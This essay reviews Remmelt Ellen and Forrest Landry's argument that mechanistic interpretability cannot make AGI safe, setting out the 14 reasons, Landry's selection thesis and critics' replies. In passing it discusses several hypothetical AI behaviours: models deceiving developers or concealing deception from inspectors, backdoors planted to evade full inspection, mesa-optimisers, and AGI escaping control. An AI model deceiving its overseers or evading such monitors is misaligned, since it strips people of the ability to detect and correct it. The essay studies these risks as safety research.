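# Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry's argument that mechanistic interpretability cannot make AGI safe

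## The post, its authors and the research it criticises

In December 2022 Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, published the post *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety*. He claimed that examining the inside of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could never stop it from eventually killing everyone, because the lethal effects would come from how its parts interact with the outside world, which cannot be seen by inspecting the parts.

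Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations its internal parts carry out. Ellen uses "AGI" to mean a self-modifying system of many hardware and software parts that can act across many domains. His case against interpretability rests on Forrest Landry's wider argument that no method can keep such a system safe.

### How researchers read a neural network

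A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good, so developers end up with a working program but no account of how it works. Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher, describes the remedy in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* as working backwards from the learned weights to algorithms that a human can understand.

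*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One neuron in its middle layers detects cars. The researchers traced its connections to the previous layer and found that it responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. "Wheel", "window" and "car" are features, properties of the input that the network represents internally. Features and the weights that join them make up a circuit, a connected group that carries out an identifiable computation. Once researchers know what the features are, they can begin to interpret individual weights. A positive weight from a wheel detector at the lower edge means that a wheel there counts in favour of a car.

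Such an explanation can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For a simpler circuit that detects curves, the team went further and set all the weights by hand according to their explanation. The resulting circuit behaved much like the original.

The car example also shows the main difficulty. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of giving it a separate neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves space, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. As a result, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.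 If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation "mechanistic". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word, from a strict one that requires a claim about causes to a loose one that includes any exploration of a model's internals. The disagreement matters little here because Ellen uses the loose sense, criticising "inspect internals" techniques in general, so his criticism also covers methods that a stricter definition would exclude.

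### Olah's comparison with a compiled program

Ellen most directly attacks *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a short June 2022 essay by Chris Olah, who also led the work on InceptionV1. Olah compares studying a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, using only the binary code that a processor runs and not the readable source code. The network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations (the signals passing through the neurons at a given moment) to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable in that memory.

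Olah uses the comparison to answer a serious worry. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no one could understand a network by going through its responses one at a time. The same is true of ordinary software, but programmers still manage to understand unfamiliar programs because the code is a finite description of what the program does for every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are large too, and engineers can often make sense of those eventually.

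Olah says the comparison holds only if interpretability researchers can divide activations into variables that can be understood one by one, as reverse engineers must do with a program's memory. Polysemantic neurons make this difficult, and Olah calls them "a really tricky problem". He also expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. Ellen thinks that even this understates the difficulty, and that networks differ from software in ways the comparison hides.

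### What safety researchers hoped to gain

Developers mostly judge an AI system by giving it tasks and looking at the results. But a system with its own aims and enough understanding of its situation could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Interpretability offered a way to examine the system's internal workings as well. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah put auditing first among four ways the research could help. Auditing "gives you a mulligan" (in golf, a second try at a bad shot), because developers who find a fault before they deploy a system still have time to fix it.

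In March 2022 Nanda, who was then at the AI company Anthropic, collected 19 such hopes in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. Some were modest, such as giving other safety researchers better data on why a model goes wrong. Others concerned regulation, or training AI systems to interpret more powerful ones. A small discussion group rated the list very informally, and ranked helping other alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) first and detecting deception second.

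Much of the later dispute depends on Nanda's case for detecting deception. He argued that training rewards a model for its outputs but gives it no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally. A model might therefore learn to deceive without its outputs revealing it, yet not learn to hide the deception from someone reading its activations. Nanda also thought that detecting deception required much less than a full understanding of the network. Researchers might manage it by sampling parts of the model and recognising the relevant circuits, so it was his fallback if interpretability proved harder than he hoped. He recorded a contrary intuition from the same discussion, that a model expecting inspection might learn to act on stored habits, with no deceptive thought present when it acted.

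These hopes for a young field have since become somewhat more modest. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for narrower work that it can test on current models. In 2022, however, researchers were still pursuing the ambitious version, which is the one Ellen's friend had in mind.

### Ellen and Landry

Ellen has helped to run AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams carry out AI safety projects. His biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists him as program coordinator. His more recent profile on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, lists him as research coordinator of the camp's "Stop/Pause area". His posts of 2025 and 2026 are largely about restraining AI companies and why AGI would escape control. The post on interpretability, part of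 the same effort, opens his series *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*, in which the next item is a list of reasons why stopping AGI is hard but doable.

Landry appears in the post mostly as an unnamed "polymath researcher". In a note added later, Ellen identifies him as Forrest, a former Pentagon engineer whose writing on the impossibility of safe AGI he edits. The general thesis is Landry's, including substrate-needs convergence. This is the idea that selection will favour AGI parts whose effects keep such parts existing and spreading, until conditions become lethal to humans. Ellen puts the thesis into terms that AI safety researchers use and applies it to their work. The specific complaints about Olah's comparison are Ellen's own, though he says he is "not an ML engineer" and has an amateur's understanding of how people reverse-engineer software.

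### From private messages to a post

The post began as a private exchange between Ellen and a friend, which Ellen dates from 8 to 29 November 2022. They first discussed why the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky does not campaign to prevent AGI altogether. Two days later the friend suggested that interpretability might one day let people understand neural networks better than the human brain. Ellen answered that this was "a non-starter to begin with", and within the hour he sent a list of 14 reasons. An email disputing Olah's comparison followed on 11 November. On 28 November the friend replied at length and pointed him to *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post by Peter S. Park, whose other work includes a survey of deception by AI systems. Park had reached a similar conclusion by his own reasoning.

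Ellen then pasted his side of the exchange as a comment under Park's post. An edited version became a separate post on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong's archive lists it under 19 December 2022, with an estimated reading time of 31 minutes.

The post is an edited chat log. Ellen copied most of his own messages word for word, tidied the spelling, added explanatory notes in italics and kept only enough of the friend's side to show what he was answering. The order is roughly chronological, although replies from 28 November appear next to the messages of 10 November that they concern. The post ends with three passages from Landry's emails. In one, Landry argues that any method of controlling an AGI depends on six conditions, none of which anyone can meet well enough. In another, he warns that people who look for one large-scale function at a time will overlook small shifts spread across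 a whole system. In the last, written after he had read Ellen's case, he treats it as one component of the larger argument.

This form makes the argument hard to assess. Most of the 14 reasons get one or two sentences each, and some of the explanation relies on analogies with holograms and the liver. The post also leaves out important premises; according to the summary at the top, it "hooks into reasoning, not covered below". When the friend asked for the single strongest argument, Ellen replied that the conclusive one required an understanding of three sub-arguments, which he named without explaining: the limits of engineerable control, the decoupling of AI's economic exchanges from human ones, and substrate-needs convergence. Landry wondered whether arguments about mechanistic interpretability "always ends up confusing things" when the real subject is the impossibility of safe AGI. Any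 step missing from the log may well be in Landry's writing, and it would be unfair to treat a private conversation as a failed proof, but the "cannot" in the title is a claim of impossibility, which requires a complete argument.

In the LessWrong archive, the post has a score of −3 and nine comments, while another post from the same day, on a theory of how AI systems form values, has a score of 150. Seven weeks earlier, Krueger (2022) had offered what he called a "handwavy" argument against the field in *Cars and Elephants*, a two-minute read with a score of 51. Hostility to any criticism of interpretability is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for Ellen's low score. His post's length, format and absolute title probably all lowered it, though votes come without reasons and are weak evidence of whether he was right.

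On the EA Forum, Park called the text "brilliant and compelling" and regretted that so many talented people were spending their time on interpretability. He wrote that such research was "very unlikely" to contribute to long-term safety, which is slightly weaker than the claim in Ellen's title that it cannot. Another commenter argued that the field was at an early stage and had set aside a system's interactions with people and its surroundings to keep the problem manageable, but would eventually have to study them.

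### Three claims under one title

Ellen moves between three claims of very different strength, often within the same message.

The mildest claim is that interpretability is insufficient, because even very good inspection of a system's internals would leave some lethal dangers undetected. Most of his 14 reasons support only this claim. Few of the people he criticises would deny it, at least in general terms. Nanda's list includes many ways in which interpretability might assist other safety work, which it could do without being sufficient on its own.

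The title goes further and says that interpretability contributes nothing in the long term. Ellen argues, roughly, that internal inspection can find errors that arise when engineers train and select a system's parts, but not errors that arise when the outside world selects parts by letting some persist and multiply. Catching those would require monitoring the system's effects on the world, and Ellen thinks any such monitoring would fall far short. Internal inspection cannot replace that monitoring, so he concludes that inspection does not help. This conclusion follows only if partial protection makes no difference to the eventual outcome, a premise that only Landry's wider thesis could supply. Ellen did not always defend so strong a claim. When the friend objected that none of his points destroyed "the prospect of any value", Ellen answered that "at the least" they made the expected value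 much lower.

Finally, he claims that interpretability research does net harm. He grants that it helps with narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. With AGI, he expects it to give engineers false confidence that they could detect dangerous effects, and to give company leaders attractive pictures for advertising their safety. He calls this "align-washing", after the greenwashing of fossil-fuel companies. This is a prediction about how people and companies will behave, so a theorem about computation could not settle it.

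Suppose an audit of a model's internals exposes a plan to deceive its developers, and they cancel the release. This would not count against the insufficiency claim, since other dangers may remain. The claim of no contribution would be hard to defend, unless cancelling the release only postponed an outcome that was coming anyway. Whether the audit did net harm would depend on what the developers did next, especially whether they stopped there or fixed the fault and, with more confidence than before, went on to build something larger.

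## Why Ellen says inspecting a network's internals is not enough

Ellen's central argument is about what interpretability could reveal even if its tools became very good. It has four steps:

1. An AGI harms people through the effects its parts have as they interact with their surroundings.
2. The computation of outputs from inputs is a tiny part of those interactions.
3. Internal inspection covers only that computation.
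4. Internal inspection therefore misses most of what matters for safety.

Suppose a model writes a message that starts a bank run. Researchers might be able to trace how the network chose each word. To foresee the panic, they would also need to know who would read the message, what those readers already believed and what they would do next, and the weights do not contain all of that. A separate critique, *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, adds that an AGI would learn as it operated and move much of its thinking into its environment. If it kept its plans in files and read them back later, for example, researchers who examined only the network would miss part of the thinking as well as its consequences.

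Ellen's argument is weakest where he draws his conclusion, because he relies on how many interactions inspection misses when he needs to show how much they matter. A computer that sends a bank transfer also warms the room, hums and draws current. The transfer is a tiny share of its physical interactions, but the only one the account holder cares about. To conclude that inspection misses most of the danger, Ellen needs a reason to think that the neglected interactions are dangerous. He takes it from Landry, who argues that selection will favour whatever effects help AGI parts to persist. Without that premise, the four steps show only that inspection leaves something out.

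### Fourteen reasons in five groups

Ellen gives 14 reasons to think that inspectors could not detect and correct every effect that threatens human survival. He presents them as a single list, but they fall into five groups.

| Group | Ellen's reasons, with his numbering |
|---|---|
| Parts and functions do not match one to one | Different code can compute nearly the same function (1). One unit of code can carry out several functions (2). Nobody knows how likely a unit is to cause side effects (3). |
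| Monitors cannot keep up with what they monitor | Monitoring one unit's local effects takes more than one unit of code (4). New errors are harder to define at higher levels of abstraction (5). Code can cause more kinds of error than its built-in checks can detect (6). |
| Prediction has limits | Often the only way to know what a program will do is to run it (8). Code cannot model all the physical interactions of its own hardware (9). Tiny disturbances can grow into large ones (12). |
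| Measurement and correction are late and incomplete | Correction lags behind the error (7). No fixed mechanism can keep changing code aligned in an unpredictable world (10). Sensors miss whatever lies below their detection limit (11). |
| Selection works against the inspector | Correcting visible faults selects for invisible ones (13). Code whose effects help it to persist will persist (14). |

Ellen explains the mismatch between parts and functions by comparing photographs with holograms. Each piece of a cut-up photograph shows one part of the scene. A hologram records how light from the whole scene interferes, so a single piece of the film can show many objects, depending on the viewing angle. Ellen thinks Olah treats a network like a photograph, with one meaning for each piece, when it behaves more like a hologram. He says that circuits and whole sub-networks also have several meanings,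 more than single neurons have, and that unlike the film, they change when developers train the network further. He uses the liver to make the same point about parts and functions. Schoolchildren learn that it filters toxins, biology students learn a long list of other functions, and specialists eventually realise that they will never capture everything it does in every context.

This is a fair warning to anyone who expects each neuron to have one job, but Olah does not. He allows a feature to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and he thinks networks without individually understandable neurons are much harder, but not impossible, to reverse-engineer. A part that does different things in different contexts is still intelligible to someone who knows the rule it follows. Physicists, for example, can calculate what a piece of holographic film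 will show from a given angle because they know the rule that connects the film to the image.

Ellen doubts that researchers can find such rules for large networks, and that doubt has held up fairly well. According to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different results when they mapped features in the same AI. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

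Ellen bases the claim about monitors on a regress, explained in comments under a later post, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023). It takes many circuits to work out, even roughly, what side effects one circuit has on the hardware and the world around it. Those circuits have side effects of their own, which take still more circuits to track, and so on. This is a problem for a monitor that has to track every side effect, but few monitors have to. For example, a few lines of code can check that a list of numbers is in order, however complicated the program that ordered it. The size of a monitor depends on what it has to detect, so Ellen would need to show that no simpler check could detect lethal effects.

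Backdoors, hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger, are a better example for Ellen's argument. He cites a result showing that attackers who control the supposedly random values from which training starts can plant a backdoor that is hidden even from an inspector with full access to the network's internals. The inspector could not feasibly find one input on which the network differs from a clean copy. Inspection fails here even though the fault is inside the network. But the result requires an attacker who is trying to defeat inspection, so it does not show that ordinary training would produce anything similar.

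One limit on prediction is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. It was already known that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Rice showed that the same is true of every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Safety would be such a property if anyone could define it exactly in terms of behaviour. In a 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry compares the problem to receiving a message from an alien civilisation. People would want to know whether the message was safe before they read it, but no algorithm could judge every possible message. He regards the theorem as one of several independent barriers to safe AGI. Ellen uses it as an analogy to argue that a self-modifying AGI would keep introducing algorithms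 that were, for practical purposes, arbitrary, so no short cut could assess what they would do.

Ellen also appeals to chaos, the tendency of some systems to amplify tiny differences until they dominate the outcome. A disturbance too small for any sensor to detect could grow until nobody could forecast the result in detail, however much they knew about the network. But people can often control what they cannot forecast. A heating engineer cannot predict the air currents in a room, but a thermostat can still keep it at 20 degrees. Ellen accepts that "some higher-level predictions" about such systems are possible, and his argument requires this because Landry's extinction thesis is such a prediction.

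Delay matters most if an AGI changes itself while it runs. To check a new circuit, an inspector has to detect its effects, compare them with some standard of acceptable behaviour and work out a correction. This takes many processor cycles, during which the effects may spread too far to correct. One remedy would be to hold back new code until it passes the check. Ellen answers in the 2023 comments that the inspector is part of the running system too, and that new code shows its full effects only when it runs with the code around it. These are serious difficulties for a system that rewrites itself continuously. They matter much less if a company freezes a model, studies a copy for a month and then decides whether to release it. Every safety instrument has limits on what it can measure, and those limits matter only if the danger lies in what the instrument misses.

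Ellen argues that correcting the faults an inspector can detect selects for undetectable ones. If a system contains 100 faulty circuits and the inspector can recognise 90 of them, the ten left after correction are all ones the inspector cannot recognise. In later comments, Ellen applies this to mesa-optimisers, parts of a trained model that optimise for goals of their own. If developers remove the mesa-optimisers they can detect, only undetected ones remain to gain influence.

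Still, the number of faults has fallen from 100 to ten, so correction has helped unless something makes the remaining faults multiply. They might spread by themselves, as in Landry's theory. Or developers might use the inspector's verdict as a training signal, which would reward anything that passes inspection, including better concealment. Training would then give the model feedback on its internal representations, and Nanda's case for detecting deception depends on there being no such feedback. Developers can reduce this risk by using the inspector only for final checks. But a company that retrains after every failed check until a model passes is still selecting for models that pass, though more slowly.

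### Olah's comparison and a changing world

Ellen repeats some of this in his email about Olah's comparison. He argues that a network's neurons can interact in far more ways than the parts of an ordinary program of the same size. He adds that people write software in a limited number of languages and with habits of thought that other people share, whereas nobody wrote the network. The friend replied that researchers could look for architectures and training methods that produce more readable networks. Ellen thought this might work for narrow AI but asked how it would work for general AI. He also objects that researchers who start from neurons ignore the layers of software and hardware underneath, though he considers this less relevant.

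A more serious objection concerns distribution shift, where a system receives different kinds of input from those it was trained or tested on. Ellen's impression is that Olah's work relies on inputs staying close to the training data. He says that many different circuits behave in ways researchers cannot in practice tell apart on such inputs, but that their behaviour diverges on inputs further from the training data.

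Olah's essay partly answers this. Olah was once "quite invested" in studying networks only over the inputs they would actually meet, but he now thinks that even this restricted set has too many dimensions. He wants to understand the mechanism because that understanding would also apply to inputs nobody has tried. Two circuits might both add correctly on all the training data, for example, while one goes wrong for numbers above a million. Tests on ordinary inputs would never tell them apart, but reading the weights might, so the existence of many look-alike circuits is, if anything, a reason to inspect a network's internals.

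Ellen's criticism of what researchers do in practice is stronger. They often choose a feature's name by looking at examples from existing data that activate it. A label such as "God" can therefore be wrong for unfamiliar inputs without anyone noticing.

Ellen argues that an AGI would itself cause much of the shift. Its outputs would change the world, which would change its later inputs and, in turn, its outputs. Training on the new inputs would add to the effect, but the loop would occur even if the weights stayed fixed. For example, a system that set electricity prices across a continent would change when people used power, and would soon face demand patterns that did not exist when its developers tested it.

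The friend called this "pretty obvious and not yet a failure mode", which seems right. Many feedback loops correct errors, and the pricing system might adapt well to the new demand. A catastrophe would require a loop that amplifies errors faster than anyone can correct them, and Ellen does not show that this one would. He offers it mainly as a step towards Landry's argument about selection.

### Whether the argument proves too much

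In the most damaging reply, a LessWrong commenter said Ellen's main argument applies to all software, because every program with inputs and outputs affects its surroundings in ways its code does not describe. According to the commenter, at least six of the 14 reasons (1, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10) also apply to any computer program, and 2, 4 and 6 arguably do too. If these reasons ruled out usefully understanding a neural network from its internals, they would also rule it out for a spreadsheet. People evidently do understand programs, so the reasons must establish less than Ellen thinks.

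Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. But we can still prove that a particular program does. Insertion sort, for example, works through a list from left to right and moves each item to its proper place among the items before it. The first item by itself is in order, and if the items so far are in order, they will still be in order after the routine places the next one. The whole list is therefore in order at the end, whatever was in it. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem because it concerns only one program.

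Several of Ellen's reasons also hold for insertion sort, but they don't weaken the proof that it sorts correctly. For example, other code computes the same function, and the computer running the routine gives off heat that the routine does not model.

The LessWrong post *Design, Implement and Verify* describes a program for which Rice's theorem does cause trouble. The program adds two numbers correctly only if an unrelated computation inside it never stops, so verifying the addition would first require solving the halting problem for that computation. But nobody who wanted a calculator would write it that way. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had made a similar point in answer to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent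 system. The response observes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that an operating system correctly implements its design.

The commenter's reply refutes the idea that these general limits make networks unintelligible, but not the claim that understanding the computation is insufficient for safety. The proof about insertion sort guarantees an ordered list, but it doesn't protect people from harmful uses of that list, such as ranking them for arrest. Engineers routinely work with the same limitation. Verifying flight-control software cannot prevent every crash, but few passengers would conclude that it contributes nothing to safety.

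### What may set AGI apart from ordinary software

Ellen's best defence is that an AGI would differ from a sorting routine in ways that matter for a proof. A proof needs an exactly defined property, and "safe for humanity" lacks the exact definition that "in order" has. The routine accepts only lists, while an AGI would take in whatever reached its sensors, including other people's attempts to manipulate it. Nobody can yet reduce a large network to a few readable lines from which to begin a proof. The proof about insertion sort also remains valid only while the routine stays the same, and Ellen's AGI modifies itself.

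Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the point about self-modification as a theorem. He represents self-modification as an operation that takes one program and returns its successor. He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program already certified as safe, whether its successor will also be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem one level up, to the property of remaining safe after a modification. He accepts that a verifier could in principle certify one fixed, finite system at one instant, although the calculation might be impossibly long, but the certificate would not carry over to the next version. He argues that using a second AGI as supervisor would not help, because any supervisor capable of auditing a general system would itself be general and would need auditing too.

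This comes closer than anything else in Ellen's post to the theorem he needs to support his title, but it still concerns a procedure that must work for every system, and developers can choose which system to build. They could use a method called proof-carrying code and build a system that installs a change only if it comes with a proof that the change preserves some safety property. Such a system would reject many harmless improvements for lack of a proof. Rice's theorem permits this because it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right.

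Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code as one of several measures that sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. CSER also suggests that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, though it warns that complex programs may still have unforeseen consequences. The disagreement is then largely about how much these restrictions sacrifice. A restricted system might be so much less useful that companies would build an unrestricted one instead, and computability theory cannot be used to predict whether they would. It is also unclear how anyone would prove that changes to a neural network are compatible with human survival.

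### Learned networks and worst cases

In 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on the theory of neural networks, replied to what he called blanket criticism of interpretability. He was answering Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another critic of the field, but his reply also applies to much of Ellen's case. Vaintrob concedes that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no inspection would find it, and he thinks a complete understanding down to the last neuron is neither likely nor desirable. But training produces learnable networks, not a random sample of all possible ones. He does not expect learnable networks to conceal their workings as thoroughly as a well-designed cipher, so in his view an undetectable backdoor is a worst case that someone would have to build.

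Vaintrob also thinks researchers may not need most of the details. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as a structure of rods and joints. The vibrations of the steel's crystals affect the structure only through a few well-understood quantities, such as heat and strain, so the engineer need not track each vibration. Networks might divide in a similar way, with simple circuits at one level and complicated behaviour such as deception at another. If only a few high-level behaviours are active as a model produces each word, checking all of them might take little effort.

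AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also argues that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the mechanistic approach suits AI at all. Vaintrob still expects work on small mechanisms to eventually lead researchers to the right large-scale description, as he thinks rough experiments did in physics.

He does not think this outcome is certain, or even more likely than not. To answer someone who says interpretability cannot succeed, he only needs to show a plausible way it could, though that gives little assurance that it will. The comparison with a bridge would fail if small changes throughout a network could add up to something dangerous without showing in any large-scale description. Landry expects such changes and thinks selection would produce them.

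## Landry's argument that AGI cannot stay safe

The word "cannot" in Ellen's title depends on Landry's thesis that the dangers that inspection misses will eventually kill everyone, no matter how well inspectors handle the others. If Landry is right, even a perfect tool for reading networks could at best delay human extinction.

Ellen's post distinguishes the process Landry describes, substrate-needs convergence, from the feedback between an AGI's outputs and its later inputs. In substrate-needs convergence, the AGI's effects on the world determine which of its parts continue to exist. Ellen thinks the feedback between outputs and inputs only makes the harm arrive sooner.

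### How selection could act on an AGI's parts

A system's substrate is the material it runs on, such as silicon chips in a computer or living cells in a person. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen starts from an AGI that maintains itself without human help. Its parts wear out, so it has to make new ones and run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply them. The argument then has five steps:

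1. The parts vary, because the AGI learns new code, alters its hardware and connects old parts in new ways.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last or to get copied.
3. Those variants become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
4. Over many rounds, the AGI's combined effects push the environment towards conditions that suit machines.
5. Those conditions are lethal to humans.

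Suppose an AGI's factories use two versions of a maintenance program. One happens to order spare parts a little early, so its machines break down less often and more copies of it stay in use. Eventually most factories run that version. If that version also lets slightly more solvent leak into rivers, pollution increases as more factories use it.

Ellen uses temperature to illustrate the conflict between human and machine needs. Chip production needs heat above 1,400 °C and computation runs best in extreme cold, while people always need something near room temperature. He admits that the example is misleading, because an AGI could measure and control temperature. His real concern is countless subtler conditions that an AGI could not control, but he does not name them. People already live near chip factories, so the argument also needs a reason why lethal conditions would spread beyond the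 factories.

Ellen says one reason they have not spread so far is that factories depend on people. A chip factory that poisoned too many of its workers or suppliers would have to close. A fully automated economy would lose this restraint, which is what he means by the decoupling of AI's economic exchanges from human ones. This is one of the more persuasive parts of the argument, but it describes the loss of only one safeguard and leaves open whether deliberate control could replace it.

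Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen defends the estimate by pointing out that machines copy code almost instantly, build hardware in days or months and can reuse functions that already exist. He compares this reuse to *Toxoplasma*, a tiny parasite that redirects the behaviour of a far more capable animal. It makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, then reproduces inside the cat that eats the rat. These are reasons to expect machine evolution to be fast, but Ellen offers no calculation that leads to 500 years.

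### Selection without a plan

Instrumental convergence is the better-known thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, an AGI might plan to build more computers to help it forecast the results of its actions. Substrate-needs convergence requires no such plan. The maintenance program in the earlier example spreads because of its effects, even if nothing in the AGI represents spreading as a goal.

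If Landry is right, giving an AGI good goals would not be enough. Inspectors who searched its networks for a plan to seize resources might correctly find none. Ellen adds that code contains no record of the physical history that caused it to persist, so inspectors could not recover that history from it. They might still notice that one version orders parts earlier than another, and they could see the leak in the river, even if they could not tell why that version succeeded.

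A commenter objected that an aligned superintelligence would notice the danger and steer away from it, since deliberate design works much faster than selection. Ellen replied that design is less comprehensive than selection. Engineers produced the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera does not heal or clean itself. He also said the commenter was assuming the point in dispute, that the system could stay aligned. That is a fair reply to anyone who merely assumes lasting alignment, but Landry's side still has to show that selection would defeat such a system's efforts, not just that selection exists.

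### Six requirements for control

In an email that Ellen reproduces, Landry argues that every method of making AGI safe is a feedback process, and that every feedback process has six requirements. A home heating system illustrates them.

| Requirement | For an AGI | For a heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Take in enough information about the AGI and its surroundings | Measure the room's temperature |
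| Modelling | Represent the aspects of the AGI that matter for safety | Represent how the radiator warms the room |
| Prediction | Forecast what the AGI will do before it acts | Expect the room to warm up when the boiler runs |
| Comparison | Judge the forecast against a standard of "safe" | Compare the temperature with 20 °C |
| Signalling | Tell whatever can intervene that it needs to | Switch on the boiler |
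| Power to constrain | Limit the AGI's inputs, internal processes or actions | Have a boiler strong enough for the room |

Landry says that nobody can meet any of the six requirements completely enough. Since control needs all of them, he counts six "at least semi-independent" arguments against safe AGI, any one of which would be sufficient.

One commenter argued that alignment didn't have to involve feedback, because developers could design an AI to want the right outcome from the beginning. Ellen answered that the world would still be more complicated than the AI's model of it, so the AI would have to keep checking its model against events. He seems to be right, since an AI that wants the right outcome still needs information about what is happening to achieve it.

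The claim about completeness is much less secure. The heating system works because keeping a room warm requires little control. Whether control succeeds depends on how much the task requires, and Landry writes in his email that AGI control would fall far below the "minimum threshold necessary" but doesn't specify that threshold. Ellen later framed the issue well by saying that any control is incomplete, so we should ask whether the control we can achieve exceeds what is necessary.

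Landry answers no, because evolution can act through every physical effect of an AGI's parts, while a controller can act only on the few effects it manages to sense, model and correct. He calls this a fundamental inequality. But it compares numbers of pathways, and the outcome depends on how strong selection and correction are. A garden bed will stay fairly clear if the gardener removes weeds faster than they grow, even when thousands of seeds blow in by routes the gardener never sees. Ellen reported that one reader of the exchange found the claim that evolution would defeat control more asserted than proven.

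### From extinction to interpretability

Landry's derivation, the last of his emails in the post, has six premises, and their support is uneven.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Safety includes everyone not dying prematurely in the long term. | A definition, and a reasonable one |
| Safety requires alignment. | Assumed |
| Alignment requires internal error correction, external incentives or both. | Assumed |
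| All error correction depends on some form of mechanistic interpretability. | Assumed, and doubtful |
| Substrate-needs convergence will cause an AGI to kill all humans. | Landry says that it "has been shown", but the derivation does not show it |
| No form of interpretability can stop or reverse that process. | Ellen argues for this from the limited scope of internal inspection |

Landry concludes that interpretability cannot provide the error correction that alignment needs.

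The fourth premise is doubtful because people can correct many errors without understanding the system that made them. A computer can detect a damaged file by recalculating its checksum, a short number computed from the contents, and then restore a backup. If the premise were true, error correction would also require interpretability, which fits poorly with an argument against interpretability research.

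The conclusion depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, because anyone who grants that AGI will kill everyone has already granted that no safety method, including interpretability, will prevent it. The derivation therefore helps show where interpretability fits into Landry's theory, but it gives a sceptic no new reason to accept the theory. It also adds nothing about external incentives, for which Landry would need the separate argument about economic decoupling.

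### When imperfect control is enough

A simple model shows what is missing between "imperfect" and "insufficient". It is only an illustration, and neither Landry nor Ellen proposed it. Suppose that a harmful variant grows by a fraction *s* in each cycle, and that inspectors then remove each copy with probability *d*. The number of copies is multiplied each cycle by

(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*).

The variant spreads only if this product exceeds 1.

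Suppose *s* is 5%. If inspectors remove 10% of copies per cycle, the product is 0.945, and 1,000 copies shrink to about three after 100 cycles. The number falls even though inspectors miss nine copies out of ten in each cycle, because the survivors are inspected again. If inspectors remove only 3%, the product is about 1.019, and the 1,000 copies grow to more than 6,000 over the same period. The break-even removal rate is just under 5%.

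New harmful variants would keep appearing, so the total might never reach zero. If ten new copies arose per cycle and inspectors removed 10%, the number would level off at around 180. Constant variation and imperfect correction therefore do not by themselves imply runaway growth. Whether people could tolerate 180 copies depends on what each one does.

Ellen answers this kind of reasoning in *The convergent dynamic we missed* by arguing that correction selects for undetectable variants. For those variants, *d* is zero, so a single copy growing at 5% per cycle would become about 17,000 copies after 200 cycles, however efficiently inspectors removed everything else. He says the same problem would affect any method for updating the inspectors.

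This defeats the simplest version of the model only if the variant stays undetectable as it spreads. A pollutant too faint to measure near one factory might be obvious once 17,000 factories release it. Landry could reply that the damage might be irreversible by then, or that the danger comes from many different variants, each too rare to notice. Both are possible, but both depend on rates and thresholds that somebody would have to estimate.

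Inspectors could also lower *s*. One commenter suggested that an AI could keep many copies of itself that constantly compare their software and shut down any copy that has changed. Ellen accepts that such methods correct errors in individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the code does not keep changing. He doubts they would work for an economy of machines that keep learning, because a checksum cannot distinguish a harmful change from a useful one. This difficulty is real, but it is also a reason to restrict how much a system may change.

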